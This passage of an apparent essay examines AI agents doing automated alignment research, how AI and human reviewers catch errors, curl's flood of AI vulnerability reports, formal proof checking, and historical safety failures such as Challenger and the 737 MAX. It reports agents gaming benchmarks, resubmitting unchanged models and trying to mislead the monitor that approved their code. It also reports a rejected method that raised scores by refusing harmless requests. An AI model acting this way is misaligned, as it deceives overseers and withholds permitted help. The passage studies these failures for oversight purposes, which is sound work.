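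The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average gives it 60%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore could not get a good score by improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success), with 82% for deception.

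The researchers checked the winning methods in three ways:

- *A held-out benchmark.* The agents never saw this benchmark or knew which one it was. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on it.
- *Petri audits.* Petri is a tool that runs automated audits as conversations of one or more turns. The methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and length of conversation.
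- *Larger models.* The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had worked on.

These methods held up better than the ones from April, and the variety of benchmarks seems to be a large part of the reason. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. A developer who looked only at the first score would have thought the method had removed most of the problem. The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each optimising a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero.

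Checks for side effects also mattered. In a week-long run on a larger open model, agents tried to fix ten failures at once. The highest-scoring version got 48 points, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The best version that passed every check got 22. The researchers caught the problem because they already knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe, and had built a check for it before the run.

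A weaker check missed some damage. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test used only 200 prompts, so it could not reliably distinguish drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points from chance.

The score also became a worse guide to safety as it rose. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, Petri rated the untrained model 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, so the audit detected no improvement between the middle and the top of the ranking. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern. The researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures, and they offer several explanations, including that small models may not be able to get much safer.

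#### Who did the checking

Most of the human checking went into the benchmarks. Before using one, people read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, they would have read 2,000 to 3,000 items. Chen and colleagues do not report how long this took, but at a minute per item it would have taken 33 to 50 hours. After that, scoring another method took almost no human time, and the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Good benchmarks can therefore let people validate far more methods, as long as the benchmarks measure the right thing.

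Claude models also proposed the methods, approved the code, and ran and graded the Petri audits. A blind spot common to all Claude models could have gone unnoticed at each of these steps. The rule-based benchmarks give some protection because they do not need a model to grade the answers.

The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people attempted, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

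In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 runs started from a person's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, experienced people apparently add more by choosing the benchmarks than by suggesting methods.

#### Suspected cheating

After the runs, Claude models read all 1,601 transcripts and flagged suspected cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some agents did more than one of these. None of the 39 methods became a reported result.

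The true rate could be higher, because nobody knows how many cheats the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The agents also had little reason to hide their cheating. Chen and colleagues expect that a model that pursues high scores more strongly could tamper with the scoring or select its results more carefully.

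#### Aligning a stronger model

One trial resembled the plan to have each model help align its successor. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

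I would put less weight on this than on the main results. Petri was an independent test in the main runs, but here it produced the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. So the 65% is more like the agents' scores on their own benchmarks than their results on held-out ones.

#### A narrower claim and a warning

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later changed the title, dropping "Reliably" and limiting the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure. The new title fits the evidence better, since they had only ever concluded in the paper's abstract that automation might soon be practical for such failures.

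Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. If a failure appears only after a model has worked alone for three days, an agent with a 48-hour budget cannot finish one trial. Capability research will have slow experiments too, but they expect it to get feedback more easily. If they are right, agents will first fix the failures that are quick to measure, and the remaining ones will take longer and longer to check while models keep improving.

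### How often reviewers catch errors

When a benchmark cannot show whether research is correct, someone has to read it. Researchers usually measure how well reviewing works by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find.

Few of these experiments use research written by AI. In one that does, *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper that agents had written and randomly divided eight machine learning researchers into two groups of four to review it. One group got the paper and its code. The other also got an audit agent that could search the full record of the research and rerun analyses. Reviewers with the audit agent found planted errors at nine times the rate of those without it, and found 14 times as many valid errors overall. This probably means that the unaided reviewers found at most four of the 36 planted errors. The experiment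 was small and used only one paper, and the team that ran it had built the audit agent. But the difference is so large that I doubt chance explains all of it.

The audit agent had a complete record to work from, which matters for AI reviewers in general. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an AI checker that looked for three faults in the work of automated research systems: test data leaking into training, choosing a measure that flatters the results, and reporting only the best of several results. When the checker saw only the paper, its accuracy was between 45.5% and 53.5%, about the same as chance. When it also had the code and logs, its accuracy rose to between 70% and 80%, though it still wrongly flagged 22% to 29% of the sound work. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that if an agent made up an entire experiment, a reviewer with only the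 paper could not tell.

The records of agents' research are often incomplete. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 collections of agent-generated research, each with a report, code and results, and found that 92 did not contain enough evidence to be verified reliably. A developer could refuse to rely on any result that lacks a full record. This rule would be easy to enforce, because an agent can save everything it does.

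There is more evidence about AI reviewers of human papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that a specialised system called Skepthical caught about 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. Stanford's Agentic Reviewer caught 41% of the same errors. Two open models built to review machine learning papers caught less than 3% in either field. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors.

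*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. This gap is worrying for automated alignment research because the agent decides what goes into the report. If it leaves out that a deception method worked in only one of forty attempts, the remaining text may contain no errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, so some systems may have found more errors just by flagging more passages.

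Pooling the systems helped because they missed different things, but AI reviewers are still less varied than people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers did, although 26% of the issues they raised were ones no human had mentioned. The rating took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, a person would need more than three hours to check an AI review with 20 criticisms.

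People and AI also tend to catch different kinds of error. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers often caught coding mistakes and invalid methods that people had overlooked, but were worse than people at interpreting statistics and applying knowledge of the field. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a similar split in reviews of 72 student projects. It also describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human reviewer agreed 86% of the time. A third check, used to settle the disagreements, found that both reviewers had made mistakes.

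Human peer review can miss even errors that are easy to find. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) analysed 100 AI-fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The sample includes only fabrications that got through review, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. But a reader can often expose a made-up citation by searching for its title, which suggests that most of these reviewers did not check the citations.

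### Research without a score

All the planted errors had known answers, and both Anthropic studies gave agents a score to raise. None of these experiments tested whether people or agents can correctly judge if a good score means a safe model, although Bowkis and colleagues expect the most dangerous mistakes in hard-to-supervise judgements like this one. For example, Sonnet 5's method closed 65% of the gap on the early version of Opus 4.8, but a developer cannot tell from this number whether the model is safe enough to release, or which dangerous behaviours the audit failed to provoke.

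Few experiments have tested agents on unscored research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents attempted two open-ended projects based on existing papers, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results in depth. One project scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. The other, David Africa, found the methods bizarre and the writing so hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

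These reviewers caught serious reasoning errors, but they were among the people who knew the subject best, and each had only one paper to read. The agents' mistakes were also obvious, and better agents may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

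## Fields where AI output has already outrun human review

Most of the reviewers in these experiments had one paper to read. In software, publishing and mathematics, people already receive more AI-generated work than they can read closely, and some have reported how they coped.

### Vulnerability reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Anyone can report a security flaw, and a small group of volunteers and paid developers investigates. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025. Its security team of seven needed between a few hours and several days to assess each one.

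The open-source project curl paid from $500 to $10,000 for a genuine security flaw, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. Many of the reports it received were AI-generated nonsense. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He tried banning people who sent bad reports, but they could open new accounts. According to ITPro, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, and none described a real vulnerability. curl then stopped paying for reports.

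The nonsense reports soon almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for most of a week that month. That was about twenty times the rate of a year earlier.

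Better models were probably the main cause, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Ending the payments may also have helped.

Better reports also take longer to check. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but has to work through a detailed and plausible one. Meanwhile, producing reports has become very cheap. Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor, in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each finding, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

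#### Accurate but overstated

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

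Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those problems were vulnerabilities. Agents doing alignment research could make a similar mistake by measuring a real effect and exaggerating what it means for safety. Rerunning the experiment would not reveal the exaggeration, because the measurement would be correct.

#### What curl tried next

In July 2026 curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. It also delayed its next release by two weeks, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), to leave time for the reports that would pile up. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he described great relief among the maintainers. No emergency had occurred, although he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

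The pause gave people a rest but did not stop the flood of reports, and curl could not safely ignore them. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected the common suggestion to disregard AI reports, since most are now accurate and leaving real flaws unfixed would put users at risk.

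Since late October, people have had to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg conceded in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, but he hopes to share the work among more people. The maintainers have also raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains why they confirmed only 11% of the scanner's findings.

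### Papers and preprints

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article summarises other people's research and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can write either without running an experiment. 404 Media quoted arXiv's complaint that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

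The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by leaving more of the checking to journals and conferences. But conferences have trouble checking papers too, as Ansari found with the fabricated citations at NeurIPS. Authors can also post their work elsewhere. Stanford Libraries reminded Stanford researchers that they could put these papers in the university's repository and immediately get a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a paper easy to cite. They can therefore still post a paper before anyone reviews it, though not on arXiv.

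### Code at AI companies

At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It does not report what share of the new code is faulty, but says many of its staff consider Claude's code about as good as human code. If they are right, the merged code would contain roughly eight times as many bugs, unless reviewers caught a larger share.

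Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it is merged. Anthropic estimated from past changes that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. That is useful because engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would have missed the rest too. Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms, which also take up reviewers' time.

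Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People are therefore still involved in most of the work, but the figure doesn't measure how well they check it. An engineer can tell an agent what to build and correct it twice without reading most of the code.

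### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking has kept up with AI. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993, but it contained an error. His corrected proof of 1995 ran to 129 pages and took months to verify (Bailey, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). In September 2026 Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, produced a version that a computer can check. It has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

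A month later, the company Axiom Math completed a much larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned it into 43.1 million lines of checkable proof in 24 days. A person reading one line per second for eight hours every day would need about four years to read it all.

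Nobody has to read it all, because both proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean has to justify every step from earlier results, all the way back to the basic axioms. A relatively small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the author was trying to cheat. People still have to trust the kernel, and they should check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms, which they can do by having Lean list the axioms it uses.

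This kind of checking also finds mistakes that human readers missed. Axiom's project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route.

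#### What people still have to check

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement people meant to prove. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement has no counterexamples. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but that proof would not establish Fermat's claim.

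Somebody therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that is about one line of ordinary arithmetic. The classification takes more work because its statement includes 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a wrong definition could change the theorem's meaning. Even so, the text to be read is a tiny fraction of the 43.1 million lines.

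A team led from Tsinghua University faced this problem while formalising parts of the same classification. Its AI system worked from the original papers, which often disagree about definitions or leave out conditions that an expert would assume. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码*, reports that the system stopped when it met a doubtful passage and handed it to a person. Even so, it formalised the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step in the classification, and three further theorems in about seven months. Fifteen people had earlier taken six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem.

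### Which responses could work for alignment research

Most claims in alignment research have no formal statement. To prove that the deception method makes a model honest, someone would have to mathematically define honesty and all the situations the model might meet. A proof checker could still confirm narrower claims, such as that a program restricting an agent's internet access meets its specification, or that a theorem about debate between AIs is valid. But most of the problem in alignment is deciding whether the formal statement captures what people care about, which is a small part of checking a proof in mathematics.

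The curl project offers a more widely useful machine check. AI-written reports now often include a reproducer, a script that triggers the reported flaw. Running it confirms the flaw, so the maintainers only have to decide how much it matters. A developer could likewise require every alignment result to come with code that regenerates its scores from scratch. This would expose most invented experiments with little human effort, although people would still have to judge what the scores mean.

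curl and Anthropic also use AI reviewers alongside human ones, and a developer can easily do the same for research. Besides the risk of shared blind spots, similar tools create extra work. The curl maintainers keep getting the same findings from different people who run the same AI tools, and they have to read each report before they can dismiss it as a duplicate.

Limits on submissions should work better inside an AI company than they did for curl or arXiv, because the company controls its agents, which cannot open new accounts or publish elsewhere. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once. An AI company could set a similar quota for each team of agents, which would give the team a reason to submit its best work first. The company can safely pause submissions altogether only if it also delays the decisions that depend on them, as curl delayed its release.

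Agents are harder to penalize for poor work because they have no money or reputation to lose, and a new model has no track record. curl asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, which takes a person a few minutes of thought but takes an agent almost no effort. A developer could instead charge the human team that runs the agents for the reviewing. If reviewing costs 400 times as much as producing the results, that team would have a strong reason to filter the results first.

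Filtering by skilled people seems to help. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published, more than any other group has found. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg gave much of the credit to the people behind the tools. Only about 15% of 809 unfiltered findings from Aisle's and another company's tools led to fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 17, 2025. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Filtering also takes up the time of people who could be reviewing.

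Finally, an overloaded reviewer can accept a lower standard. The curl project did something close to this when it stopped treating some unlikely flaws as vulnerabilities, but it announced the change and published each decision for anyone to dispute. If curl dismisses a real vulnerability, an outside body can also overrule it. A company reviewing its own agents' research in private has no such restraint, and outsiders couldn't tell if its checks had become weaker.

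## Historical decisions made on unvalidated safety analyses under deadline pressure

Organisations relaxed their own safety checks in private long before AI did any research. A few of these decisions are documented almost hour by hour, because people died and investigators questioned those involved. In the space shuttle, Boeing and nuclear cases below, people under pressure from a schedule or a rival relied on an analysis that nobody had validated for their situation. With the COVID-19 vaccines, regulators shortened the validation openly and kept checking the vaccines once they were in use.

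### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. The designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but on some flights it scorched or eroded them. Thiokol and the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, calculated how bad the erosion could get. In March 1984 they put the maximum at 0.090 inches. A ring had still sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches cut away, so they accepted the erosion and kept flying, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

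In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained how weak the calculation was. It assumed that erosion rose with the heat to the power of 0.58, an exponent fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the fitted value, so real erosion could easily be double the prediction. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, when the latest version of the model allowed at most 0.070. The model covered only rings that had sealed, which this one never did. Marshall blamed its method of leak-testing the joint, and flights continued.

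Nobody had established how the rings behaved in the cold. The coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), had let more soot past them than any other. In a bench test in 1985, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. The flight records pointed the same way, but managers looked only at flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The undamaged flights change the picture. The rings had suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

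(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300.

Anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have done this sum before the launch.

Both organisations were short of time. NASA wanted to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff, but it scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission found that NASA did not appear to have based this rate on what its workforce could handle.

The pressure also affected the safety records. After the nozzle erosion, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint meant to hold until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and engineer Brian Russell drafted the request to close the joint problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked him why,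 he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

#### The teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with 26°F forecast for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they would not recommend launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to close the gap. NASA staff asked him to quantify the danger. He could not, because he had been trying to get the data since October and still did not have it, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying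 until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

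Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that its boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he couldn't. Even hindsight would not have proved it, because five of the joints held, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at a hearing.

The evidence was inconclusive, so this reversal of the burden of proof decided the matter. Inconclusive evidence was enough to stop a launch that had to be shown safe, but not one that would go ahead unless someone could show it was unsafe. Nobody announced the change, and Lund did not notice it until several days later.

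On the morning of the launch, ice covered the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as advice against launching. The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission criticised NASA for again seeming to demand proof that launching was unsafe.

The officials with the final say, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard about the teleconference. Challenger launched at 11:38, a joint in the right booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

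#### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman also asked engineers and managers how likely a shuttle was to be lost on any one flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and management said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The record of earlier rockets did not support this estimate, since 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought extra care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each shuttle used two of these rockets as boosters.

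NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole program, or about 1 in 68. The expected number of losses over that many flights was 1.35 using the engineers' figure and about 0.001 using the managers'.

### Columbia, 2003

The commission recommended that NASA fly only as often as its resources allowed, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes how the agency reduced the demand for launches. NASA flew less often but still did not resolve every old anomaly. Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the orbiter since the first flight in 1981, although the design rules forbade it.

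On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program that was essentially a spreadsheet based on earlier flights and small-scale impact tests, according to FlightGlobal. The foam was roughly 400 times the size of the debris used to calibrate Crater, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Crater was also meant for the heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit the carbon panels on the wing's front edge.

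Even so, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this prediction because the program had overestimated the damage from small debris within its validated range. They assumed that it would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger, which was outside that range.

Managers had already decided that foam was harmless. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which someone would have had to resolve before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study, first due after one more launch and then postponed until after Columbia's planned return. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam loss would not happen again. The board found that this estimate left out known cases and flights without usable photographs. The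 board counted seven losses in 72 photographed flights, or about 10%.

NASA had promised to meet a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, a module of the International Space Station. After large cost overruns, the White House and Congress had in effect put the agency on probation, and it had to show that it could keep to a schedule. According to the board, NASA's new leaders dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. A delay to any shuttle flight, even one that did not go to the station, could put the date at risk.

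Engineers tried three times to have military cameras photograph Columbia's wing in orbit, but managers turned them down. The engineers had to show there was a problem first, which they could not do without the pictures. In 1988, by contrast, NASA had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the shuttle the day after a debris strike.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew. That summer, investigators fired a block of foam at 777 feet per second into a panel taken from Atlantis. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the foam smashed a hole in the panel and that the damage surprised the testers. NASA could hardly have set up this test while Columbia was in orbit, but it had known about the foam for more than twenty years.

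### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. Boeing first assessed the safety of a version that could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed a handling problem at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment it had given the Federal Aviation Administration still contained the smaller figure, as the *Seattle Times* reported in March 2019. The assessment also did not account for MCAS activating again each time the pilot corrected it.

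Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. Later simulator tests did not reproduce the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so nobody checked the four-second assumption under realistic conditions.

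Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient jet announced in December 2010. When American Airlines decided to order Airbus jets the next summer, Boeing chose to put new engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing also had a reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

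In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, an automated flight control system on the 737 MAX. It could, but Boeing kept the design. An outside reviewer might have questioned it, but the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and its own specialists did not fully understand how MCAS had changed.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and 189 people died. Regulators then reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019.

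### Castle Bravo, 1954

American physicists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded about 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, roughly 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

They treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks it apart, which also makes tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions:

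⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The prediction had therefore left out how more than half of the lithium would behave. No earlier American test could have exposed the mistake, because the country's first hydrogen bomb had used liquid deuterium and no lithium.

The pressure came from the Soviet Union, which had tested a bomb with lithium fuel in August 1953. Nobody is known to have challenged the assumption about lithium-7. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the project, later told the historian Richard Rhodes that the team had missed the reaction entirely. Forecasts the night before the test showed the winds becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead on 1 March. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September.

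This case would have been the hardest to prevent by listening to dissenters, because there seem to have been none. Measuring how lithium-7 behaves with fast neutrons might have exposed the error, but someone would first have had to think it worth measuring. Unvalidated predictions can also miss in the other direction. Koon, a test five weeks after Bravo, produced about a tenth of the one megaton expected.

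### COVID-19 vaccines, 2020

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had much better evidence. In a trial with more than 43,000 participants, 170 people caught COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose. 162 of them had received a placebo and eight the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95%.

The trial could not show how long protection would last, and it was too small to find rare side effects. About 21,700 participants received the vaccine. If a side effect occurs in one person in 50,000, the chance that none of them would have it is (1 − 1/50,000)^21,700, or about 65%.

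By November 2020, COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, and President Trump had pushed for a vaccine before that month's election. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in advance how much checking it would give up for speed. It asked for at least half of trial participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose, compared with about six months for full approval. It chose two months partly because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance, but the FDA published the requirement anyway in papers for its advisory committee. The requirement made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

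On 10 December, 17 committee members voted for authorisation, four voted against it and one abstained. Some of the doubters thought there was too little evidence on 16- and 17-year-olds. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

Health officials then used monitoring systems to look for what the trial could have missed. Within weeks they found severe allergic reactions at a rate of about 11 per million first doses. In 2021 they linked the vaccine to heart inflammation, mainly in young men, and the FDA added a warning. Officials also paused the use of a different vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, for ten days after six people developed a rare kind of blood clot, out of about 6.8 million doses given. Protection against infection faded over the following months, but protection against severe illness lasted much better.

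Companies saved much of the time without weakening checks, by overlapping stages of testing that normally follow one another and manufacturing millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a trial had failed, they and the governments backing them would have thrown the doses away and lost money, but nobody would have received a useless vaccine. An AI developer could, for example, prepare a training run around an unvalidated method in the same way, while keeping the option to cancel the run.

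The vaccine comparison applies less well to releasing the model itself. A rare side effect harms a few people first, and doctors can then stop giving the injections, but a developer might be unable to correct the mistake of releasing a highly capable misaligned model.

### How confidence outgrew the evidence

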